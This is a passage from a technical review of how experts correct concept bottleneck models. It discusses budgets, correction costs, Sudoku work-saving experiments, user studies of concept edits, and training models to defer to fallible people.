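A hospital could set aside part of the budget for checking randomly chosen concepts, including those on inputs that the model labels confidently. If the model gives 0.95 to each of 500 such concepts, about 25 should turn out to be false. If the experts find 60, the model is overconfident, and recalibrating it would improve every later ranking. Each random check would probably bring less immediate benefit than checking a top-ranked concept, and no study appears to have measured this trade-off for CBMs. A memory of past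 mistakes like Steinmann and colleagues' could also help by flagging confident predictions on inputs that resemble earlier failures. However, someone must first discover those failures, which also requires checking cases that look easy.

### Whose cases go unchecked

When the inputs are people's scans or applications, a shared budget means an expert examines some people's cases closely and never looks at others. This can be reasonable, because a clear scan needs less attention than an ambiguous one, and giving both the same number of checks does not give both patients the same chance of a correct diagnosis.

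The difficulty arises when the model is overconfident about one group of people. Suppose a model reports 0.97 for a concept in images from two clinics, and it is right 97% of the time at the first clinic but only 85% of the time at the second, which uses a different camera. The gain formula multiplies the effect on the label by 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029 in both cases. The correct factor for the second clinic is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.128, more than four times as much. Some checks that should go to patients at the second clinic, who need them most, would go to the first clinic instead.

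Abstention can also burden a group when the model is justifiably less certain about it. The model abstains on more of that group's cases, so those people may wait longer for a result, although a person will eventually see their case. Joren and colleagues warn that abstention can widen differences in coverage and accuracy between subpopulations, and that the cause may be hard to trace because it could lie in the concept annotations, the model's concepts or how the two interact. They suggest that a suitable policy for choosing checks might reduce the differences, but did not test one.

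One such policy would guarantee every case a minimum number of checks and share out only the rest. Another would give each group its own budget, which requires knowing which group each case belongs to. Either policy would lower average accuracy somewhat if the scores are reliable, and might raise it if they are not. Neither has been tested on CBMs, and CUB is a poor dataset for a first test because majority voting has removed the differences in the labels between birds of the same species.

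## What corrections cost in deployment

An intervention curve counts corrections and doesn't measure the radiologists' time that a hospital pays for. Two policies that need the same number of corrections can differ in cost, because one may pick concepts that take longer to judge, need more computing or make the expert open more cases. Recent work often leaves these differences out. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a good fixed order of concepts lowers intervention cost by an order of magnitude, but it measures cost as the number of corrections a simulated user makes.

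### Computing time and expert time

In 2023, Shin and colleagues set out a simple cost model. With slightly different symbols, the cost of labelling one input with n corrections is

total = t_g + N · t_f + n · t_c,

where t_g is the time for one run of the concept predictor, t_f the time for one run of the label predictor, and t_c the time an expert needs to look at the input and fix one concept. N is the number of runs of f, and it is the only term that depends directly on the score used to rank the concepts. Random order and UCP need one run, for the final label. CCTP needs three, because the program also has to compute the original label and its derivatives. ECTP and EUDTP need 2k + 2, which covers both possible answers for each of the k concepts, the original label and the final one.

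For CUB, Shin and colleagues measured 18.7 milliseconds for g and 0.03 milliseconds for f on a single graphics card. They took t_c from the annotation times recorded in the dataset, which came to about 0.7 seconds per concept. With 112 concepts, ten corrections cost the following:

| | UCP | ECTP |
|---|---|---|
| Running g | 18.7 ms | 18.7 ms |
| Running f | 0.03 ms | 6.8 ms |
| Ten corrections | 7,000 ms | 7,000 ms |

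ECTP's 226 runs of f add about 7 milliseconds to a total of 7 seconds. If ECTP saves one correction in every hundred photographs, it makes up for this computing time. Recomputing the scores after every answer also adds little time. It means trying both answers again for each unchecked concept, which takes about 2,150 runs, or 65 milliseconds, over ten corrections.

Corrections take far more of the expert's time than computing time. In UCP order, 12 corrections per photograph halved the label error. At 0.7 seconds per correction, that would take about 13.5 hours over the 5,794 test photographs of CUB. Random order needed 43 corrections per photograph to halve the error, which would take about 48 hours. The extra computing for ECTP over the same photographs would take 39 seconds.

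The comparison reverses when f is slow or corrections are quick. On CUB, a run of f would have to take about 3 milliseconds, a hundred times longer than it does, before ECTP's extra runs took as long as one correction. Shin and colleagues explored such cases with 100 synthetic concepts and an f that ran 100 times faster than g. If a correction takes only as long as one run of g, ECTP's extra runs take as long as two corrections. If f is also as slow as g, they take as long as 201 corrections, and a random policy could correct all 100 concepts in less time. Shin and colleagues regard expert answers this fast as hypothetical, and on CUB a correction took 37 times as long as a run of g. Such fast answers are more plausible when they come from software, as in some of the 2026 robot tests by Skirzyński and colleagues, where a language model made the corrections.

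Some methods also need far more runs of f than ECTP. Joren and colleagues' uncertainty propagation needs 131,072 runs for 17 concepts. At the speed measured on CUB, these would take almost 4 seconds if done one after another, which is as long as five or six corrections take. Running many of them in parallel would greatly reduce this time.

### What the 0.7 seconds measures

The figure of 0.7 seconds is one concept's share of the time a crowd worker took to answer a question covering several concepts, not the time an expert needs for one check. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, annotated each photograph by answering 28 questions that covered 312 attributes. The question about belly colour, for example, offered 15 colours. Shin and colleagues divided the time for each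 question by the number of concepts in its group and averaged the results. If they counted only the 112 concepts that most CBMs keep, about four per group, a whole answer took very roughly 3 seconds. If they counted all 312, it took closer to 8.

A separate yes-or-no question probably takes longer than 0.7 seconds too. Wah, Branson and colleagues built a bird identification system, described in *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, that asks a non-expert to click on body parts or answer questions about attributes. In their illustrated example, the user took 3.7 seconds to click on the head, 3.0 to click on the body and 4.3 to say whether the bill was black. At 4.3 seconds per check, ten corrections take 43 seconds instead of 7. One example is weak evidence for an average, but a longer time per check makes ECTP's computing matter less.

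That system also chose its questions by weighing how much an answer was expected to reveal about the species against how long it was expected to take, whereas an earlier version had only counted questions. Time also matters for CBM policies because Shin and colleagues found that ECTP tends to select slow concepts first. When they replaced the flat 0.7 seconds with the average annotation time of the concepts selected at each step, ECTP kept its place relative to random order, but its early corrections took longer than average. If its first five corrections took 1 second each, random order would make seven in the same time, so plotting results against the number of corrections would exaggerate ECTP's early lead.

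Shin and colleagues don't explain the tendency. The model may also predict the concepts that people judge slowly with less confidence, which would raise their ECTP scores. Part of the tendency could come from how the answering time was divided, since a concept in a small group receives a larger share.

### A price for each concept

In 2022, Chauhan and colleagues assigned different costs to different concepts. In the CheXpert chest X-rays, someone without medical training can recognise a fracture or a support device such as a tube, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or a physician, and other findings need a radiologist. After consulting domain experts, the team set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for very easy, moderately difficult and very difficult concepts. Nobody timed the readings, so these costs are informed judgements. A cost can also represent a fee to a data provider or the loss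 of privacy from asking about sensitive information.

For CUB and OAI, where they had no such information, they drew prices at random between 1 and 7 and averaged the results over ten draws. This tests whether the policy can adapt to unequal prices but says nothing about what birders or radiologists find slow. They rescaled every set of prices to add up to 100 and plotted accuracy against the total spent. (For CheXpert they used the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy.)

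For the same spending, CooP did better with its price term than without it, and both versions did better than the baselines. Chauhan and colleagues show the results only as curves, so the experiment is better evidence that the price term helps than of how much.

CooP subtracts γ times the price from a concept's score, while Skirzyński and colleagues divide value by price on the Sudoku boards. These rules can rank concepts differently. Suppose the uncertainty and importance terms give one concept a combined value of 0.8 and another a value of 0.4, and their prices are 10 and 1, which CooP would rescale to 1 and 0. The cheaper concept then scores 0.4 under CooP for any γ. The expensive concept scores 0.5 and ranks first with γ = 0.3, but scores 0.3 and ranks second with γ = 0.5. Dividing value by price gives 0.08 for the expensive concept and 0.4 for the cheaper one, so the cheaper one ranks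 first by a wide margin. The best choice depends on what else the expert could do with the nine units saved.

CooP can also leave part of its budget unspent, because it stops when the highest-scoring concept costs more than what remains, even if a cheaper concept would still fit.

All of these rules assume that the effort of checking a concept doesn't depend on what the expert has already checked. Chauhan and colleagues state this assumption and leave removing it to later work. The assumption is often wrong. Bogani and colleagues tested a model that detects phishing emails from three concepts, such as whether the message puts the reader under time pressure. Someone has to read the email to judge any of the three, and judging the other two then takes little extra effort.

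### Checking a whole group at once

Concept groups are the simplest case in which an expert can settle several concepts with one look, because naming a wing colour usually rules out the others. Shin and colleagues selected groups by the average score of their concepts, and the simulated expert corrected every concept in a selected group. The table shows how much correction it took to halve the label error on CUB. The third column assumes four concepts per group, the average for 112 concepts in 28 groups.

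| Order | Groups corrected | Concepts in those groups | Concepts if corrected individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11 | about 44 | 43 |
| UCP | 7 | about 28 | 12 |

When concepts were corrected in random order, grouping made hardly any difference per concept. In UCP order, it more than doubled the number of concepts corrected, because the expert had to go through every concept in a group to reach the one or two doubtful ones. Shin and colleagues add that concepts from the same group tend to give the model less information than the same number from different groups.

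Averaging the scores causes a further loss. If the model gives one concept in a group a probability of 0.5 and the other three 0.01, the group's average entropy is 0.215. A group with four concepts at 0.1 averages 0.325 and ranks higher, although the model is nearly certain about all four. CCTP suffered most from averaging and no longer beat random order. Shin and colleagues suspect that groups need a different score.

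A person's time depends on the number of questions as well as the number of concepts. UCP needed 7 group questions or 12 individual ones. Group questions are therefore faster if naming a bird's wing colour takes less than about 1.7 times as long as saying whether its wings are brown. If the two take equally long, group questions save about 40% of the time. The flat 0.7 seconds per concept misses this saving because it counts the time for four concepts at every group question. The saving shrinks if the values aren't mutually exclusive, since a person may have to consider every colour for a patterned wing.

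### Work saved on Sudoku boards

When a model may abstain, checks should reduce the work that people still have to do. Skirzyński and colleagues (2026) measure this with a quantity they call WorkSaved:

WorkSaved = coverage − average share of concepts checked per input

Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 boards without help. A person then checks 3 of the 27 concepts on each of the other 40 boards, which lets the model label 10 more. Coverage is 70%, the checks cover 4.4% of all concepts, and WorkSaved is the difference, 65.6%. An extra check is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 27 chance of letting the model label another board.

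Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block of a Sudoku board contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 boards, half of them valid, with some digits typeset and others handwritten. They rendered the boards at 50 pixels per cell, where the handwriting is legible, and at 10 pixels, where it is hard to read. The target was 99% accuracy on the boards the models labelled. The checks were simulated and all cost the same.

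The table shows WorkSaved in percent at 10 pixels, averaged over ten runs, with final coverage in the last column. The ECBM design trains concept detection and label prediction jointly.

| Model | No checks | Up to 1 check per deferred board | Up to 3 | All 27 allowed | Coverage, all 27 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 58.8 | 63.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 88.5 |
| CEM | 36.4 | 38.3 | 41.6 | 53.4 | 64.7 |
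| ProbCBM | 39.6 | 40.7 | 40.5 | 26.5 | 66.3 |
| ECBM | 34.5 | 52.7 | 54.0 | 43.4 | 58.5 |

An end-to-end network without concepts labelled only 4.3% of the boards at this accuracy target, so most of the saving comes from having concepts at all. For the plain CBM, three checks raised WorkSaved by almost 8 points. Allowing all 27 added nearly 18 more points of coverage, but the extra checking offset all of that gain. For ProbCBM, unlimited checks raised coverage from 39.6% to 66.3% but required checking 39.8% of all concepts, so WorkSaved fell. The size of the fall is uncertain because the final figure has a standard error of almost 15 points. The results for CEM and ECBM also varied a lot, partly because in some runs no threshold reached the accuracy target on the validation data, so the model deferred every board.

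Many boards stay unresolved because f is unsure about invalid boards that break only a few rules. With every concept correct, the plain CBM gave an 89% probability of being valid to boards that broke two rules, the fewest an invalid board can break here, and 54% to boards that broke four. The model abstains at probabilities like these. At 10 pixels, 29% of the plain CBM's deferred boards and 51% of ProbCBM's stayed deferred even with every concept correct. At 50 pixels, CEM was more certain about boards with a few broken rules, and only 12% of its deferred boards stayed deferred.

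A person who has checked all 27 rules knows whether the board is valid, and one broken rule is enough to reject it. WorkSaved doesn't account for this. It deducts the checks and also counts the board as work still to be done, so an unresolved board with 27 checks counts as two boards' worth of work. If the person's verdict settled these boards with no further work, ProbCBM's 26.5% would rise to about 60%. The loss from too many checks is therefore partly due to how WorkSaved counts work, although it would be real in an office where a different employee had to review each deferred case from the beginning.

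Validation data can be used to estimate the best number of checks before deployment. Skirzyński and colleagues tried eight budgets between 0 and 27 checks per deferred board on the plain CBM. WorkSaved peaked at three checks for the sharp boards and eight for the blurred ones. Choosing the budget on validation data lost only 0.5 to 0.6 points compared with the best budget on the test data. This choice gained 3.1 points over no checks on the sharp boards and 11.9 on the blurred ones. The method requires validation data with true labels and true concepts. These were free here because the boards are generated, but a hospital would have to pay for them.

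The accuracy target affected the workload more than the checks did. At 10 pixels, lowering the target from 99% to 95% raised the plain CBM's WorkSaved without checks from 58.8% to 77.4%. At targets of 90% and 95%, every model saved at least as much work with unlimited checks as with three. The relative weight given to each type of check mattered less. When checking a block counted twice as much as checking a row or column, WorkSaved with up to three checks stayed within 3 points of the result with equal weights.

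Skirzyński and colleagues expect these patterns to carry over to document checking, such as checking whether a tax or immigration form has a response in every mandatory section, because a valid form also has to meet many conditions at once. They warn that the absolute savings may be smaller on real data. None of the three studies (Shin et al., Chauhan et al. and Skirzyński et al.) timed clinicians or document reviewers at work, so applying their figures to a clinic or an office is an inference.

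### The working day under equal and shared allocation

For the same number of corrections, a shared budget did at least as well as equal allocation on CUB under nearly every score. The cost model used in that comparison omits the time spent opening a case, switching to another one or waiting for a batch to fill. The following calculations include invented values for these times to show when the added time could outweigh the difference in accuracy.

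Suppose a clinic has 100 scans and a budget of 200 checks shared across them. Opening a scan and finding the relevant region takes 30 seconds, and each check then takes 5 seconds. The 200 checks fall on 40 of the scans.

| Plan | Times a scan is opened | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation, two checks per visit | 100 | 67 minutes |
| Equal allocation, one concept across all scans, then the next | 200 | 117 minutes |
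| Shared budget, checks sorted by scan | 40 | 37 minutes |
| Shared budget, strict order of scores, never two checks in a row on one scan | 200 | 117 minutes |

The shared budget can be the fastest plan or one of the slowest, depending on how the clinic orders the work. If the program computes all the scores once, the clinic can sort the selected checks by scan, so the expert opens each scan only once. If the program recomputes the scores after each answer, the expert may have to go back and forth between scans. As a compromise, the expert can finish one scan before moving to the next, with the program recomputing scores only within the current scan. Sharing also loses its time advantage in this example if a doctor has to open every scan to sign the report, because both plans then need 100 openings and take 67 minutes.

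The time it takes to open an input also affects which check has the highest score per second. In the previous section's example with three inputs, the two highest ECTP scores were 0.327 for c₁ on input B and 0.141 for c₁ on input A. Once the expert has opened B and answered c₁, another check on B takes 5 seconds, while the first check on A takes 35. Checking c₂ on B still scores about 0.05, or 0.01 per second, compared with 0.004 per second for c₁ on A. A policy that ranks checks by score per second would therefore choose c₂ on B and waste the check, because c₂ can no longer change B's label.

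Only the shared budget requires waiting. If a clinic ranks its scans once a day and they arrive at a steady rate, the average scan waits 12 hours before anyone knows whether it needs a check. Ranking every hour cuts the average wait to 30 minutes but leaves fewer scans to compare each time. The wait may not matter for a routine knee X-ray, but it would be unacceptable for a suspected stroke. A cut-off score avoids the wait but makes the number of checks unpredictable.

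Equal allocation makes the workload easiest to predict because the number of cases determines the number of checks. A true shared budget also fixes the total number of checks, but not the number of cases the expert must open. Under policies that check only deferred cases, both numbers depend on how many cases the model defers. In the Sudoku test, the plain CBM deferred 20% of the boards at 50 pixels and 41% at 10 pixels. With up to three checks per deferred board, 1,000 boards needed about 570 checks at 50 pixels and 1,080 at 10 pixels. A worse scanner could therefore nearly double the staff's work under the same policy and with the same number of cases.

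A single budget is too simple where specialists are scarce. Chauhan and colleagues' CheXpert experiment counts one radiologist's answer as equal to ten easy ones, but ten free hours for a nurse don't give a radiologist a free hour. A hospital could give each profession its own budget. Nurses might check support devices on every scan, which is easy to schedule, while a program sends the radiologist only the scans where an answer is most likely to change the label. Each scan that needs both people would then have to be opened twice and would wait for whichever of them is busier. The experiment doesn't cover this arrangement because it counts all answers against one budget.

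## How real and imperfect experts intervene

Most experiments described so far assume that the expert checks whatever the policy selects and always gives the true value. Two research teams have watched people use CBMs, and others have simulated experts who make mistakes. In the user studies, people left most of the wrong concept values uncorrected, changed some that were right, and made many edits only to see how the model's output would change.

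### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two studies in 2026 with 705 participants in total. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people sorted photographs into the two sparrow species. Participants worked under one of four conditions:

- They received no support.
- They saw only the label that the model predicted.
- They saw the label and the six concepts, with detected concepts in blue and the others in grey.
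- They saw the same display and could click a concept to switch it on or off, which updated the label.

Each participant classified ten items. The model was right about eight of them, so anyone who always followed it would score 80%. Participants received no feedback, but the five most accurate in each condition earned a £5 bonus.

The team chose tasks that differ in how familiar the subject is and how subjective the concepts are. Most people know emails well, but few can name sparrows. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion, while anyone can see whether a bird has a striped chest. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

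The table shows the percentage of items that participants classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, with no significant differences among them. Seeing the concepts, however, helped people when the model was wrong. On those emails, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. For sparrows, only the two conditions with concepts were significantly better than no support.

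The last two rows give the most direct estimate of the benefit of being able to intervene, because the groups differed only in whether they had that option. Having it added at most one point, but groups of about 90 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The sparrow study's team also excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks. About two thirds of those who failed had been in the group without support. To even out the groups, the team assigned the last 151 recruits to specific conditions instead of randomising them. The results were the same for the first 400 recruits alone, but the exclusions may have left unusually attentive participants in the group without support.

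### What people changed

Participants changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correct ones (22% against 9% for emails and 33% against 5% for sparrows), but they left most of the wrong concepts unchanged. About a third of the participants who could intervene never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows).

Even a low rate of unnecessary changes matters, because most predicted concepts are right. Suppose the model gets one of an item's six concepts wrong. At the sparrow rates, participants would fix 0.33 concepts per item on average and make 0.25 correct ones wrong (5 × 0.05). At the email rates, they would fix 0.22 and make 0.45 wrong, so their changes would reduce overall accuracy. Fixes and new errors would balance if the model were wrong about 13% of the sparrow concepts or 29% of the email concepts.

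This calculation is probably too pessimistic. The instructions also invited participants to switch concepts to see whether the label would change, so some edits were not meant as corrections. A language model produced the email annotations, so some "unnecessary" changes may have been reasonable disagreements.

An intervention policy that points people to the concepts most likely to be wrong could reduce both kinds of mistake. Neither study tested such a policy, since participants saw all six concepts and chose which to change.

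### Self-selection

Participants classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Participants chose when to intervene, so the nine-point difference for sparrows isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of intervening. Someone who studies a photograph closely is more likely to notice a wrong concept and also more likely to recognise the bird without the model's help. The team's statistical model adjusts for differences in average accuracy between participants and between photographs, but not for how much attention a participant gave to a particular photograph.

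Comparing people instead of photographs has a similar problem. Excluding the 30 participants who never intervened raised accuracy in the interactive sparrow group from 83% to 86%, which was barely significantly better than the label alone (p = 0.049). But this removed the least engaged people only from that group.

Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in the email study. Their appendix weakens this argument slightly. Excluding inactive participants from the email study raised the odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds with no support, although the group still did not differ significantly from those who saw only the label. A more convincing test would randomly assign the concepts each participant has to check.

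Wrong concepts can also make people reject a correct label. When the model labelled a sparrow correctly, participants who could see but not change the concepts tended to follow the model less often as more of the concepts were wrong. Participants who could change the concepts showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant on its own, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts. Simulations miss this effect because they measure the model's label rather than the person's final decision.

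### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* reports two smaller studies from 2025. In one, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM with 22 concepts provided a second opinion, which was correct for seven of the ten images.

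In the other study, 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack each. From the second game on, a CBM suggested moves based on concepts such as the total value of the player's cards. Some players had a model that chose the best move 99% of the time in tests, and others had one whose accuracy the researchers had deliberately reduced to 81%.

Participants who could intervene used a slider to set each concept anywhere between 0 and 1. The researchers counted an intervention as a correction if the participant changed the concept only once and set it within 0.1 of either end. They counted all other interventions as adjustments.

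| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People who could intervene | 12 | 52 |
| People who did | 7 | 23 |
| Interventions | 93 | 243 |
| Corrections | 48 | 83 |
| Adjustments | 45 | 160 |
| Interventions that changed the model's label | 14 | 29 |

Adjustments include both exploration and doubt. Many were probably exploration, since players returned a concept to roughly its original value in 60 of the 243 Blackjack interventions. Players who saw concepts without heat maps of the image mostly made adjustments on the accurate model (44 of 55 interventions) and corrections on the inaccurate one (47 of 73).

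Players explored less as they got to know the model, but they kept intervening on wrongly predicted concepts at a steady rate. A budget that counts every edit would therefore overstate how many corrections new users make.

Interventions did not significantly improve the combined accuracy of people and model. Dermatologists who intervened diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who did not (p = 0.46). In Blackjack, players who intervened did not choose significantly better moves than those who had sliders but did not use them (p = 0.195).

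With the inaccurate model and no heat maps, players who intervened chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who did not. With the accurate model, the figures were 83.8% and 86.6%. These comparisons have the same self-selection problem as the sparrow study, and each experimental group had only 13 players, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. The dermatology study also had no group without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped the doctors.

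The doctors agreed with the model's first label on 65.6% of the images where they intervened and 81.8% of the others. The paper concludes that intervening brings people's trust closer to the model's true accuracy of 70%. However, doctors who already doubted a label may have been more likely to check its concepts.

In the dermatology study, people's edits generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but mostly made the model's labels less accurate. The researchers suspect that the model relies on different concepts from those the doctors use. Leakage could have the same effect, and may have done so in Shin and colleagues' experiments on SkinCon. In either case, more careful experts would not solve the problem.

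Users seem able to improve a model when they are the authority on its concepts. They are the best judges of their own interests, for example, whereas a dermatologist can misjudge a lesion. The paper cites a 2023 recommender system, inspired by CBMs, that describes each user's interests as concepts. When users edited these concepts, the accuracy of the recommendations improved by 20% to 47%.

### Learning when to ask a fallible person

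The Deferring CBM of Pugnana and colleagues, which can ask a person about any concept or about the label, takes the person's mistakes into account during training. For each concept or label v, let mᵥ be the model's answer, hᵥ the person's answer and tᵥ the truth. The training objective is to minimise

Σᵥ { [model answers] · [mᵥ ≠ tᵥ] + [model asks] · (λ + [hᵥ ≠ tᵥ]) },

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and λ is again the price of a question.

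A neural network can't minimise this sum directly because the number of mistakes changes in jumps. The team therefore uses a smooth substitute. If p(k) is the probability that the model gives to answer k and p(ask) the probability that it gives to asking, the basic version is

lossᵥ = −ln p(tᵥ) − (1 − λ) · [hᵥ = tᵥ] · ln p(ask) − λ · [hᵥ ≠ tᵥ] · Σₖ ln p(k).

The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the true answer. The second rewards it for asking the person when the person is right, and the third rewards it for answering by itself when the person is wrong.

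This loss leads to the same rule for asking as the original penalty. If the model's best answer is right with probability a on a group of similar inputs, and the person is right with probability r, the average loss is lowest when the probability of the best answer is proportional to a + λ(1 − r) and the probability of asking is proportional to (1 − λ)r. Asking has the higher probability only when r exceeds a by more than λ. For example, when a = 0.7 and λ = 0.1, the model asks a person who is right 90% of the time, because the weight is 0.81 for asking and 0.71 for the best answer. If the person is right 75% of the time, these weights are 0.675 and 0.725, and the model answers by itself.

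Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the original objective if the predictors for the different concepts and the label share no trained weights. To meet this condition, they freeze the part of the network that processes the image and train a separate small predictor for each concept.

Training also requires a record of the person's answers alongside the true values, which few datasets contain. The team therefore simulated most of the people:

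- On a synthetic dataset, the simulated person gives the right answer 100%, 80% or 60% of the time.
- On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures, the labels come from real people, but the concept answers are always right.
- On CUB, the program draws the concept answers at random, based on how uncertain the original annotators were, but the label answers are always right.

The table shows results on the synthetic data with a person who is always right. All figures except λ are percentages. The last two columns give the person's workload when they may be asked about both concepts and labels.

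| λ | Accuracy, asks about both | Accuracy, concepts only | Accuracy, label only | Concepts the person answers | Labels the person answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8 | 90.7 | 98.2 | 91.8 | 69.9 |
| 0.10 | 98.0 | 91.9 | 88.0 | 75.9 | 34.8 |
| 0.20 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 51.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.30 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 20.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 0 | 0 |

The high accuracy requires a lot of human work. At λ = 0.1, the person answers three quarters of the concept questions and a third of the label questions. At λ = 0.2, the person still answers half of the concept questions, and accuracy is less than 6 points higher than with no help.

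On CIFAR-10H, the concepts can't separate some classes, such as cats and deer. With no penalty for requesting human input, the full model reached 98.4% accuracy and still labelled about 82% of the pictures itself. Accuracy was only 90.7% when people could provide concepts but not labels. If the concepts are incomplete, a person sometimes has to supply the label, even if their answers about the concepts are accurate.

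Asking about concepts brought no advantage on CUB, partly because of how the person was simulated. The simulated person sometimes misjudges a belly colour but always knows the species. Real people can usually judge a belly colour more reliably than they can identify a species, which is why they correct concepts. In two of the example photographs, the simulated person gives wrong answers about an upper tail and a belly colour that the picture doesn't show.

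Pugnana and colleagues also use the same λ for concepts and labels, although they expect concepts to be easier to judge. Their model learns the strengths of one person, so a clinic with several doctors would need to collect answers from each of them or extend the method.

### Two helpers with the same average accuracy

A helper's average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful they will be. Skirzyński and colleagues compared two imperfect helpers on their robot pictures. One was a simulated expert with 80% accuracy on every concept. The other was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answered from the picture with about 80% accuracy overall. The expert's answers recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's recovered only 11%.

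The difference came mostly from one concept, whether the robot has knees. The CBM predicted it no better than chance, so this concept needed correction more often than any other. The language model was right about knees only 50% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two helpers' answers about knees and changed nothing else, the helpers' gains swapped too.

The next table shows the CBM's accuracy in percent when it uses the seven concepts that actually determine the robot's type.

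| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect helper | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Up to 1 | 91.8 | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Up to 3 | 91.8 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| All | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |

When the simulated expert makes more than one correction, accuracy falls, probably because the later checks are of concepts that the model already predicts correctly more than 80% of the time. Extra corrections from a perfect expert do no harm, so an intervention curve based on perfect answers would not show that the simulated expert should stop after one correction.

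Expert errors can substantially change an intervention policy, as the three inputs from the section on shared budgets show. There, c₁ alone decides the label, and its predicted probability is 0.9 on input A, 0.5 on B and 0.99 on C. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and every answer replaces the model's prediction. Checking c₁ then reduces the chance of a wrong label on B from 50% to 20%, but raises it from 10% to 20% on A and from 1% to 20% on C.

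| Checks | Expected wrong labels, perfect expert | Expected wrong labels, 80% expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| c₁ on all three inputs (equal allocation) | 0 | 0.60 |
| c₁ on A and B, c₂ on B (shared budget) | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| c₁ on B only | 0.11 | 0.31 |

With a perfect expert, equal allocation is the best of these plans. With the 80% expert, it achieves almost nothing, and the best plan uses only one of the three checks. Scores such as ECTP can't account for this because they measure how far an answer would move the label, not how likely the answer is to be right. A simple remedy is to skip any concept on which the expert is less accurate than the model. This requires estimating the expert's accuracy on each concept, since the average would have hidden the language model's weakness on knees.

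### Answers that people are unsure about

People can also be unsure of their answers. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins and colleagues, 2023) examines how concept-based models handle uncertain answers and suggests that training on uncertain concept labels may help. Pugnana and colleagues use its method of turning the annotators' uncertainty on CUB into random answers, so their simulated person can be wrong but never tells the model "I'm not sure".

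In one set of user studies, participants could express doubt by setting a slider to a value such as 0.7, but the recorded values don't show whether they were unsure or just exploring. In the other, Bogani and colleagues let participants only switch a concept on or off. They argue that a slider makes little sense for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the dealer's card is a ten.

In their interface, a second click restores the model's original value, so a participant who agrees with a weakly detected concept cannot confirm it. A concept with a probability of 0.6 stays at 0.6. In most simulations, confirming that concept would raise its probability to 1, which can change the label.

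A model that accepts uncertain answers needs a rule for converting them into concept values. Suppose someone is 70% sure that c₁ is true on input B. Setting c₁ to 0.7 gives a label probability of 0.741. Running f once with c₁ true and once with c₁ false, then weighting the results 70 to 30, gives 0.678. The second rule, like the uncertainty propagation of Joren and colleagues, suits an f trained only on zeros and ones.

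The model can also combine the person's answer with its own prediction instead of replacing it. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time says that c₁ is false on input A, where the model gives it 0.9. If their mistakes are unrelated, Bayes' rule gives

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

Passing 0.69 to f gives a label probability of about 0.77, so the label stays positive. Replacing the prediction with 0 would lower the probability to 0.175 and make the label negative. On input B, where the model predicts 0.5 for c₁, the same answer would lower c₁ to 0.2 and make the label negative. The combined rule therefore gives more weight to the expert where the model is unsure. Its estimates become overconfident if the expert and the model tend to make the same mistakes, for example because the photograph is blurred.

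### Reusing past corrections

Stored corrections save expert time but can also repeat an expert's mistakes. If an expert gives a wrong answer and the memory system of Steinmann and colleagues reuses it on ten similar images, the mistake is repeated on all ten without anyone checking them.

Reusing a fallible expert's corrections can still help if the system does so only where the model performs badly. The uncorrected model had mislabelled nearly all the bird images that the memory selected, so even mediocre corrections would probably have improved the labels. Expert error is another reason to keep the similarity threshold strict, because a wrong stored correction does the most harm on images the model already labels correctly.

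Other researchers use feedback to change the model itself. Bogani and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which users revise the prototypes, or typical examples, by which a model recognises a concept. A mistaken revision could affect every later input that depends on the prototype, whereas an operator can delete a bad entry from a memory of stored corrections. A clinic that stores corrections could ask a second expert to check each one once, before it is first reused.

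## How intervention policies are compared

Researchers compare intervention policies by simulating corrections on a test set and measuring how much the model's predicted labels improve. The ranking of policies can change with the measure, the trained model, the dataset, the rule for setting corrected concept values, and the treatment of concepts not visible in the image.

### Curves, areas and halving points

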